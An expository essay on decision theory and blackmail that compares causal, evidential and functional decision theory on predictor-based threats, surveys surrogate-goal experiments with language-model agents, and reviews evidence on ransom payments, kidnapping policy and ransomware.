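Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can change this result. In this theory, an act's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 that he predicted each box. Box A then has a 0.75 chance of holding at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of holding $100, so she values it at 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, which makes the envelope the better choice.

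Given this result, Solomon says, causal decision theorists can either adopt a risk-averse version of CDT or dismiss the intuition on the grounds that such caution is irrational. He admits that the risk-averse version doesn't always favor the envelope. An agent who is sure that the Frustrater predicted the envelope expects $50 in each box and will prefer either box to the envelope, however cautious she is.

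He thinks that risk aversion may also make the psychopath button less troubling. With the numbers above and r(p) = p², Paul values pressing at −90 + 100 × (the probability that he is not a psychopath)². He now stops deliberating when his credence that he will press is about 0.0015, instead of 0.056. So a risk-averse Paul prefers pressing only when he is almost certain that he won't press.

But a CDT agent won't buy Ahmed's coin however cautious she is, and Solomon accepts that this case needs some other answer. Leaving aside the cost of travel, she always believes that one of the cities offers at least an even chance of survival for free. The coin offers exactly an even chance and costs a dollar, so she doesn't see it as the safe option.

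### Could anyone set such a trap?

A causal decision theorist may wonder whether these problems could ever arise, since they rely on predictors with strange powers. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) examines this question for Newcomb insurance, an unstable variant of Newcomb's problem also due to Ahmed. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor is more than 75% accurate.

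If the agent plans both moves together, only two plans are undominated, and both include betting that the prediction was wrong. Taking one box and making this bet yields $75 whatever the predictor expected. Taking both boxes and making it yields $175 if he expected her to take one box, and loses $25 if he expected her to take both. The second plan looks better if she thinks he more likely than not expected one box. But the more she leans toward taking both, the less likely this seems, so her choice undermines itself as it does in Death in Damascus.

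Neal imagines that a display shows her current choice and that she can change it by pressing a button. A hidden timer makes her current choice final when it reaches zero. A bell rings when exactly ten minutes remain, but she cannot judge ten minutes to within a few seconds, so she doesn't know exactly when time will run out. Each time the other plan looks better, she presses the button. She spends about half the time on each choice. Her final choice depends on when she last pressed, and a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change that timing. A CDT agent can therefore end up randomising without a coin and without ever deciding to.

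An ordinary predictor, who works from facts such as age and education, cannot foresee a choice made in this way. If he is equally likely to have predicted one box or two, and her final choice is independent of his prediction, he will be right half the time. This contradicts the stipulation that he is right more than 75% of the time. Neal concludes that nobody could set up the problem for agents like her without simulating their thoughts in detail.

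His argument also seems to apply to Death in Damascus. If Death were merely a shrewd judge of character, he would catch every traveler who reliably stays but miss about half of those who waver until the last moment. This is the Death in the top rows of Schwarz's table, against whom the CDT agent does better. To be sure of catching the CDT agent, Death would have to follow her reasoning through every reversal.

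If Death made his prediction by simulating her, Neal would say that she could not tell whether she was the real traveler or the simulation. Her decision might then determine Death's prediction, and a CDT agent would have to count that among the effects of her choice. In the insurance problem, Neal finds that counting this effect can still leave a CDT agent wavering, but reasonable ways of ending the wavering lead her to a sensible decision.

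## Blackmail by someone who can predict you

Death comes for the traveler whatever sort of person he is, but a blackmailer can choose his victims. Threatening someone who won't pay brings the blackmailer trouble and no money, so if he can predict who will pay, he may never threaten a person who would refuse. That is a good reason to be someone who would refuse. It is much less clear whether it is also a reason to refuse when a threat arrives anyway.

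### A threat that depends on the prediction

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and the agent, and he has written a program that will publish it online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. He wants the money but not the scandal, so he predicts what she would do and starts the program only if he expects her to pay. She learns of the threat from a letter that goes out when the program starts.

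If a letter arrives, a CDT agent pays, because the program is already running and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because refusing would be conclusive evidence that publication is coming. The blackmailer can work this out, so he knows that both are safe targets. An FDT agent refuses. She reasons that the blackmailer would have foreseen her choice, so if she refuses, he left the program alone and she loses nothing, but if she pays, she loses $1,000.

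If the blackmailer always predicts correctly, people who would refuse to pay never receive a letter. To make the case harder, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that he threatens everyone who would pay, and that he has a 0.0009 probability of mistaking someone who would refuse for someone who would pay.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Cost once a threat arrives | Expected cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
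| Pay | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0.0009 | $1,000,000 | $900 |

An FDT agent chooses by the last column, so she refuses to pay. She refuses even after the letter arrives, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will certainly cost her $1,000,000. She accepts this loss because a policy of refusing is $100 cheaper on average.

The margin is thin. If the error rate were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the higher rate as 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.) In general, refusing is the cheaper policy when

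P(threat | refuse) / P(threat | pay) < demand / loss.

With these figures the right-hand side is 1/1,000. If the blackmailer overlooked half of the people who would pay, the expected cost of paying would fall to $500, and refusing, at $900, would be the worse policy.

The rule also implies that large demands are easier to refuse. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the original version, in which the target is an AI system that trades on the stock market. A researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as he releases the virus against refusers less than two-thirds as often as against payers, and even a mediocre predictor would be that selective.

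With the $1,000 demand, the blackmailer gains $1,000 from each payer, but he occasionally makes mistakes, so he loses an average of $900 on each refuser he considers. If refusers make up more than about 53 percent of the people he considers, he loses money overall.

### A letter that only carries news

In XOR blackmail, also due to Soares and Fallenstein, the danger doesn't depend on the agent. XOR means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she won't. The letter explains this arrangement, and she has just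 opened it.

| Policy | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying means that she certainly has no termites and refusing means that she certainly does. But the owners' policies don't affect which houses have termites. If one house in ten is infested, owners who would pay lose $100,900 on average, and those who would refuse lose $100,000. Paying wastes far more in the original version, where the bad news is a business scandal with a 0.4 percent chance, the loss is $150 million and the demand is $100 million. A policy of paying then costs $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for refusing.

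Knowing herself better doesn't stop the EDT agent from paying, though Ellery Eells hoped it would help her in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she already knows that she will. She also pays when the predictor is imperfect. If the chance of termites is 50 percent before the letter arrives and the predictor is right only 51 percent of the time, then after the letter the chance is 49 percent given that she pays and 51 percent given that she refuses. That difference is worth $20,000 to her, so she still pays the $1,000.

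CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites says that she would still have received the letter, still have had termites, and lost another $1,000, which implies that the predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and that the house would still have had termites.

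| | Mechanical blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Pay, because refusing is news of a $1,000,000 loss | Pay, because paying is news of a sound house |
| CDT | Pay, because only payment stops the program | Refuse, because payment doesn't remove termites |
| FDT | Refuse, because refusers rarely face the threat | Refuse, because the policy affects only the letter |

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debates with an anonymous correspondent whether to pay in response to the termite letter. The correspondent thinks that never paying is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best for someone who knows she will get a letter. Soares replies that, with an accurate predictor, either only infested houses get letters or only sound houses do. The agent chooses between these two arrangements,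 and all she achieves by paying is the second, in which a letter means that her house is sound.

This reply is persuasive because the letter changes nothing that matters. The reply doesn't apply to mechanical blackmail, where the letter means that a program is running and that paying $1,000 will stop it.

### Choosing a policy before the letter comes

Before any threat arrives, CDT and EDT agents in mechanical blackmail also want to be agents who refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares note that both would pay to bind themselves to refusing in advance, which would save them the whole $1,000 against a perfect predictor. But a CDT agent who has missed her chance to bind herself will still pay the blackmailer if she is threatened.

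Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to when an agent weighs her options. Usually she takes account of what she has observed and then looks for the best act. Under policy selection, she uses the probabilities she held before observing anything to find the best policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make. She then does what the policy prescribes for what she has observed. In mechanical blackmail, an agent who starts from the letter compares $1,000 with $1,000,000, while an agent who selects a policy compares $1,000 with $900. Decision theories of this kind are called updateless because the agent picks her policy before she updates her beliefs.

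A version of CDT that selects policies would refuse in mechanical blackmail, but it would still pay in what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail. Here the researcher with the virus has already copied the AI system's original source code, and will study the copy to predict whether the system would pay. The system then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay. A CDT agent sees no benefit in the rewrite because nothing it does now can affect the copy. It may give up as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects the virus to come anyway and would then save $50 million by paying. An FDT agent expects the copy to reason exactly as it does, so it rewrites itself and expects the researcher to foresee this.

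In the MIRI exchange, Soares says that people can follow such policies without a binding device, as they do when they keep a promise or a New Year's resolution. A 2026 forum post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, goes further and proposes treating refusal as a matter of commitment instead of decision theory. An agent who refuses would then be cooperating with her past self, who would have wanted her to refuse. The post gives the same practical advice but suggests that people will find it less absurd in this form.

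### Why not just pay?

Schwarz finds it absurd to refuse. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing can't build a useful reputation. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", so he thinks this reason is irrelevant to someone who has already been threatened.

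Schwarz's example needs an extraordinarily accurate blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the rule above, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. An FDT agent facing the blackmailer with the 0.0009 error rate would pay the dollar. But Schwarz can stipulate any accuracy he likes, and anyone who shares his reaction to the case will share it at any error rate above zero. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

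The main argument for FDT is that FDT agents end up better off, and Schwarz replies that this depends on which people we compare. In mechanical blackmail, people who get the letter and pay end up $999,000 better off than those who get it and refuse. But across everyone the blackmailer considers, those who would refuse are better off by $100 on average. Schwarz thinks the fairer test of a theory is how well it handles a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. Someone designing an agent to do well over its whole life would care about the average across everyone.

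A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that the victim shouldn't be so sure she is real. To predict her, the blackmailer has to consider what she would do after receiving the letter, so she might exist only in his reasoning, and her refusal would then protect the real victim. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more vivid example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if he expected her to take the right one. His predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he had put the bomb in the left box because he expected her to take the right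 one. She is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anyone else.

An FDT agent takes the left box despite the bomb. She reasons that if her procedure outputs "left", the simulation did too, so the left box is safe and free. This policy is hard to fault. It saves $100 nearly every time and risks death with probability 10⁻²⁴, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values her life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. But this agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring to choose the one that brings the most utility. An agent who refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail after receiving the letter also violates this principle.

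Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, answers in the comments that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. A policy should then be scored over all the ways things might have gone, and the bomb-taker does very well by that measure. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier probabilities gives silly results in ordinary life. Suppose a man expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tried both and prefers hummus. By his earlier beliefs, he should still choose avocado. Demski replies that even by those beliefs, the policy "eat whichever I turn out to like" scores better than "always eat avocado". An updateless agent can therefore learn from experience as usual, and she departs from ordinary practice only where someone else's conduct depends on how she would respond to what she learns.

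Another commenter asks what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, a person who sees one knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent will pay the $100. The paradox requires that the simulated agent saw the bomb too.

These replies show that FDT is internally consistent, but they assume that earlier probabilities are the right standard, which Schwarz and MacAskill deny. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing must be right in Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. But a critic can accept this dependence in blackmail and still think it no longer matters to someone who is already reading the letter.

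Both critics explain the appeal of refusing in other ways. MacAskill would apply CDT to dispositions as well as acts, as in the compromise over Newcomb's problem, so it can be right to become someone who refuses even though refusing is wrong. Schwarz would change what the agent wants. A proud CDT agent who would give up more than $999,000 to avoid submitting will refuse in mechanical blackmail, and a blackmailer who can see her pride will leave her alone. If he blackmails her by mistake, she loses the million, as an FDT agent does, but she prefers that to submitting.

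MacAskill also observes that few real predictors reproduce a person's reasoning. If a blackmailer predicted from the victim's nationality, an FDT agent would pay, as a CDT agent would. Under FDT, a victim should therefore refuse only if the blackmailer's forecast depends on how she decides, and she may be unable to find out whether it does.

### Supposing the impossible

Another objection concerns FDT's main drawback, which is that a refuser can consider paying only by imagining that a fixed function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz points out that mathematicians make such suppositions only to derive contradictions from them, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime number. Since anything follows from a contradiction, an agent who supposed that her procedure output "pay" could conclude both that the blackmailer would threaten her and that he wouldn't. Blackmail adds the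 oddity that the FDT agent favors refusing because she imagines a world without a threat, where there is nothing to refuse.

Soares answers in the MIRI exchange that every theory has this problem. A deterministic agent will do only one thing, so any alternative she considers can't happen, and he thinks theorists disagree only about which impossibilities an agent should imagine. Schwarz doesn't accept this description of CDT. He argues that a CDT agent who considers taking one box can imagine a world in which her procedure outputs "one box", and that such an agent is possible.

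Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, supports CDT but argues that FDT can usually avoid reasoning from impossible suppositions. The phrase "my decision procedure" can mean the particular function the agent in fact uses, or whichever function she uses, which might have been a different one. On the second reading, "my decision procedure outputs refuse" could have been true or false. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if she is certain which function she runs. Hardly any humans are, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then, because philosophers already have several accounts of how to reason from impossible suppositions, but he leaves open which would work best.

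For a human victim, this is a weaker objection than Schwarz's dollar. She can easily ask what would happen if she were the sort of person who refuses, but it is harder to say why the answer should matter once she has the letter.

### When the blackmailer commits too

All the arguments for refusing assume that the blackmailer consults his prediction before he acts. He might instead build the program to run regardless of what he predicts. Payers and refusers are then equally likely to be threatened, so refusing no longer deters him. An agent who knows this does better to pay, according to FDT as well as the other theories. In the table, each cell gives the agent's result first and the blackmailer's second.

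| | Agent pays | Agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |
| Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | −$1,000, +$1,000 | $0, $0 |

If the agent is certain to refuse, the blackmailer should threaten only people he expects to pay. If the blackmailer is certain to threaten everyone, the agent should pay. In either case, neither would regret their own policy, so each wants to commit before the other chooses.

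Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic economic study of such moves. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has improved his bargain by making his own position worse. But the seller could have made a similar bet first, and if both have done so without telling each other, there will be no sale. Threats require the same kind of commitment because carrying one out usually hurts the person who made it. A target can defend herself by committing first or by making sure she can't receive the threat.

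The philosopher David Gauthier, whom Soares and Fallenstein credit as a forerunner of policy selection, applied similar reasoning to the agent making the threat. In 1984 he argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention will probably deter an attack, then it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. By 1994 he had changed his mind and held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter doesn't pass this test.

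Derek Parfit made this point against Gauthier with a story about two self-interested people on an island, each of whom can see what the other is disposed to do. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him. He threatens to blow them both up unless he gets the other's coconuts. The other can protect herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, because threatening someone who ignores threats is pointless. Parfit agreed that it could be rational to make oneself a threat-ignorer. Like MacAskill, he denied that it would then be rational to ignore a threat that the threat-fulfiller was going to carry out.

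If threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers can both choose to commit to their policies, whoever commits first ends up with the coconuts. If they commit at the same moment, both die. Daniel Kokotajlo described this in 2019 as the problem of commitment races. Each party has a reason to commit before the other does, and therefore before thinking carefully or learning much about whom it will meet. When the parties are good predictors, the commitments need not happen in any particular order. A blackmailer may resolve to threaten everyone because he predicts that the agent will give in to someone who won't back down, while she resolves never to pay because she predicts that he won't threaten someone who never pays. FDT doesn't settle who should yield, because that depends on whose policy responds to whose, and FDT has no general account of such dependence.

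Whether refusals deter a blackmailer depends heavily on how much it costs him to carry out his threat. In mechanical blackmail, a man who threatens everyone gains $1,000 from each target who pays and loses $1,000,000 carrying out the threat against each one who refuses, so he profits only if more than 99.9 percent pay. If carrying out the threat cost him just $100, he would profit if more than about one in eleven paid. A few refusals can make blackmail unprofitable at the higher cost, but at the lower cost he will keep making threats, and quite often carrying them out, even if most of his targets refuse.

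### Giving threats a harmless target

When deterrence won't work, a possible remedy is to make carried-out threats less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one such proposal with Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions, and Alice, who wants him out of the local market. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his agent withdraws. Bob can prepare for this by giving the agent a surrogate goal, telling it to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to herself and with the same chance of success. If the agent gives in, Bob is no better off than before. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses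 $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Because the arrangement leaves Alice no worse off, she has no reason to try to commit against it before Bob commits to it. It works only if she believes in it and the agent cares about both threats equally. Even then, she gains nothing by switching to the harmless threat. Bob could encourage her to switch by making his agent a little less willing to yield to ordinary threats, but that would also change how the agent treats people who have never heard of the arrangement.

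Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on large language models could adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its online directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same sum of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the models hadn't just learned to ignore what was being threatened.

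In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Before adding the surrogate goal, the researchers therefore wrote instructions that made the models' behavior more varied and sensible. They sampled 20 answers for each scenario and counted a method as successful if the model gave in to the surrogate threat about as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

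The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on example answers that treated the two kinds of threat alike. A three-step method split the task across separate conversations. The model decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The researchers also tried this method with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

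Matching the responses wasn't enough, because Bob doesn't want an agent that tries to prevent money from burning in general. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to any threat, and measured how much each method changed the models' choices.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in choices when no threat is involved |
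|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Nearly as good as fine-tuning | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model |

The simple prompt shifted these unrelated choices by more than 10 points when used without step-by-step reasoning. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on those scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so often that they had usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

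The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. A larger gap is that nobody played Alice, so the researchers measured whether an agent responds to both threats in the same way but did not test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to burning money. Their agents also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, and it is unclear what the matching response to a burned $100 would be.

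## Ransom: how paying affects the number of later threats

A blackmailer who can predict who would refuse him can avoid threatening those people. Most kidnappers and extortionists can't predict this well, but they can see who paid last time. Paying can therefore bring more threats even if nobody can predict what a particular victim will do. Researchers can also count ransom demands, so there is some evidence about ransom, though it is messy.

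### When refusing is the cheaper policy

Suppose an organisation expects demands for a ransom R over the next ten years. If it always pays, it receives n₁ demands and spends n₁R. If it never pays, it receives n₂ demands. The extortionists carry out each refused threat with probability q, causing a loss L, so refusing costs n₂qL on average. Refusing is the cheaper policy when

n₂qL < n₁R, or equivalently n₁/n₂ > qL/R.

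An organisation that pays attracts n₁/n₂ times as many demands as one that refuses, and refusing a single demand costs qL/R times as much as paying it. If qL/R is below 1, the organisation should refuse even a demand that will never recur. If it is above 1, only the extra demands that paying brings can justify refusing.

Suppose criminals lock a haulage firm's computers and demand $100,000 for the key. If the firm refuses, it has a 50% chance of losing records worth $400,000, so refusing costs $200,000 on average. If this were the only attack, the firm should pay. But if paying brings three attacks in ten years and refusing brings one, always paying costs $300,000, while always refusing costs $200,000 on average. The firm should refuse if paying more than doubles the number of attacks.

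A government may face kidnappers abroad who take ten of its citizens a year if it refuses to pay ransoms and twenty if it pays. They demand $2 million per hostage, release every hostage it pays for and kill half of the others. Paying therefore saves five lives a year for $40 million, or $8 million each, which is less than US regulators commonly accept when they judge safety rules. If the government values a life at $10 million, qL/R is 2.5, so it should pay even though paying doubles the number of kidnappings.

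This result could easily change because the formula leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. Refusing costs the equivalent of $50 million and paying costs $40 million, so paying's $10 million advantage disappears if the twenty ransoms buy enough weapons to kill one more person. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Paying also means that ten more people are held captive each year.

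### Do concessions bring more kidnappings?

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) gives the most direct estimate of the extra kidnappings. It uses data on politically motivated kidnappings worldwide from 1978 to 2013 to compare three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say they make no concessions; the rest of the European Union; and ten "Concessionaires" that reportedly pay (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers of each group's citizens won a concession.

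| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. A Poisson model treats kidnappings as scattered events occurring at an average monthly rate. A changepoint model allows that rate to jump, and the Bayesian method estimates when it jumped and how uncertain that estimate is. The model also includes the kidnappers' past negotiating successes, to see whether more kidnappings follow those successes.

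They found that such successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978. The United States and United Kingdom avoided the 87 percent increase by mostly refusing to make concessions. By Jenkins's account, concessions raised the median rate by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 percent for the Concessionaires after 2008. Earlier, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) had also found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

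The government in the example should still pay if doing so less than doubles the number of kidnappings. But these percentages don't show what would happen to a government that always paid. Even kidnappers of the Concessionaires' citizens won a concession in fewer than one case in four, and kidnappers of Americans did in about one in ten. The estimates come from comparing countries that sometimes concede with countries that concede less often.

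Jenkins is much less confident that refusing deters anyone. RAND began studying the question in 1972 and early on compared three South American countries. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the US ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to bargain, and kidnappings continued there too. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which the RAND researchers attributed mostly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible.

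Later kidnapping figures are hard to interpret. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, only about eight a year, and the annual totals show no clear effect of the no-concessions policy the United States adopted in 1973. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates seized from 2001 to 2016. Americans were the largest group, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken.

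Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing prevents it. These are the same claim if both compare paying with refusing, but a wave of kidnappings after a ransom is easy to see, while nobody can count the kidnappings that a refusal prevented.

### What the kidnappers want, and whom they can choose

Some of the disagreement makes more sense from the kidnappers' side. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled hostage-taking as a game. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that a kidnapping attempt fails. The terrorists then decide whether to try, and if they capture a hostage, the government either concedes or refuses. In a simplified version, they try when

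s(pR + b) > k,

where s is their chance of capturing a hostage, p is the chance that somebody then pays, R is the ransom, b is whatever else they gain by holding a hostage, and k is the cost of trying, including the risk of arrest. A government that never concedes can lower p, but it leaves b unchanged.

For terrorists, b can be large, because a hostage brings publicity, provokes a crisis for the government and can shield the group from bombing. Sandler expects Americans to remain the top target whatever their government does. He told Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, that paying would only increase the number taken. The United States can therefore have the most hostages even if its policy of not paying reduces their number.

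Secret and private payments give kidnappers some chance of being paid even when the government has a policy of refusing. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. The United States has never applied its policy to families and employers, who often pay. A kidnapper may therefore reasonably expect money for an American hostage, so classifying the United States as a country that refuses to pay is only partly right.

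Kidnappers may also be unable to choose their victims by nationality. Jenkins describes gangs in conflict zones that seize any foreigner they can and sell the captives to terrorist groups. A ransom from Germany would then endanger Americans as well as Germans. Comparing nationalities would show no effect of paying, even if ransoms greatly increased the total number of kidnappings. But this can't fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues found that concessions increased kidnappings of the conceding countries' own citizens. Geography may explain part of that, since Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans.

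The risk of arrest also affects how many kidnappings follow a ransom payment. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, yet kidnapping for ransom is rare there because kidnappers expect the police to catch them. Paying encourages kidnapping most where the police are weak.

The evidence on what happens to hostages is more consistent. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but 33 percent of their British hostages and 25 percent of their American ones. Across all types of captor, 43 percent of American hostages had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19 percent of all Western hostages. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, while all four of its American hostages died.

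If ransom policy explained the whole difference in outcomes among jihadists' hostages, refusing to pay would leave 75 percent of hostages unfreed and paying would leave 19 percent. Paying would then leave fewer people unfreed unless it roughly quadrupled the number of kidnappings. Policy probably explains only part of the difference, because jihadists had other reasons to kill citizens of the country that was bombing them. But jihadists were hostile to France too, and French hostages came home much more often. New America reports that 12 of the 16 French deaths in its data came after a failed rescue in 2010, after which France tried to pay less and attempt more rescues.

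### Why governments break their pledges

A government may conclude that refusing to pay is the best policy and still pay when kidnappers take somebody. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) explains that a no-concessions pledge is time-inconsistent in the 1988 model, meaning the government wants to make it in advance but may not want to keep it later. Before a kidnapping, the government doesn't know who the hostage will be. If the hostage is important enough, refusing is worse for the government than conceding. Israel, for instance, had a policy of not negotiating but was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

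Kidnappers can foresee this, so a pledge deters them only if they believe it. Lapan and Sandler found that deterrence also requires that both sides have full information, that terrorists gain only from concessions, and that the government spend enough on security to prevent successful kidnappings. In practice, all four conditions are doubtful. A constitutional ban on concessions or a heavy penalty for making them would make the pledge more credible by binding the government in advance, as a target of blackmail might bind herself. A government that expects more kidnappings also has a reason to keep its pledge, because conceding would damage its reputation.

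A hostage's family has even less reason to refuse, because paying gets their relative back and the next victim will almost certainly be a stranger. Sandler describes a concession as "essentially trading one for one", because each hostage a government frees by giving in leads to about one more kidnapping. In the earlier example, where paying doubled the number of kidnappings, each ransom led on average to half a kidnapping more, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If each ransom led to one more kidnapping, the sum would grow without limit. Each payment would free one hostage and lead to the capture of another, and when someone finally refused to pay, the hostage held at that point would face the same risk as the first.

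### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for it. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studies 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using combined records from the Dutch police and an incident-response company. Of the victims, 119 (24.7 percent) paid. Three of those who paid never received a decryption key, and eight received one that worked late or only partly. At least nine of those who paid (7.6 percent) faced a further demand afterwards.

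For most of these victims, paying ended the demands. If later attacks fall mainly on other organisations, the deterrent benefit of refusing goes to them. n₁ and n₂ are then nearly equal for any single victim, and the victim should pay whenever qL exceeds R. Repeat demands may be more common elsewhere. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a survey by the security firm Proofpoint in which 22 percent of British payers faced another extortion attempt.

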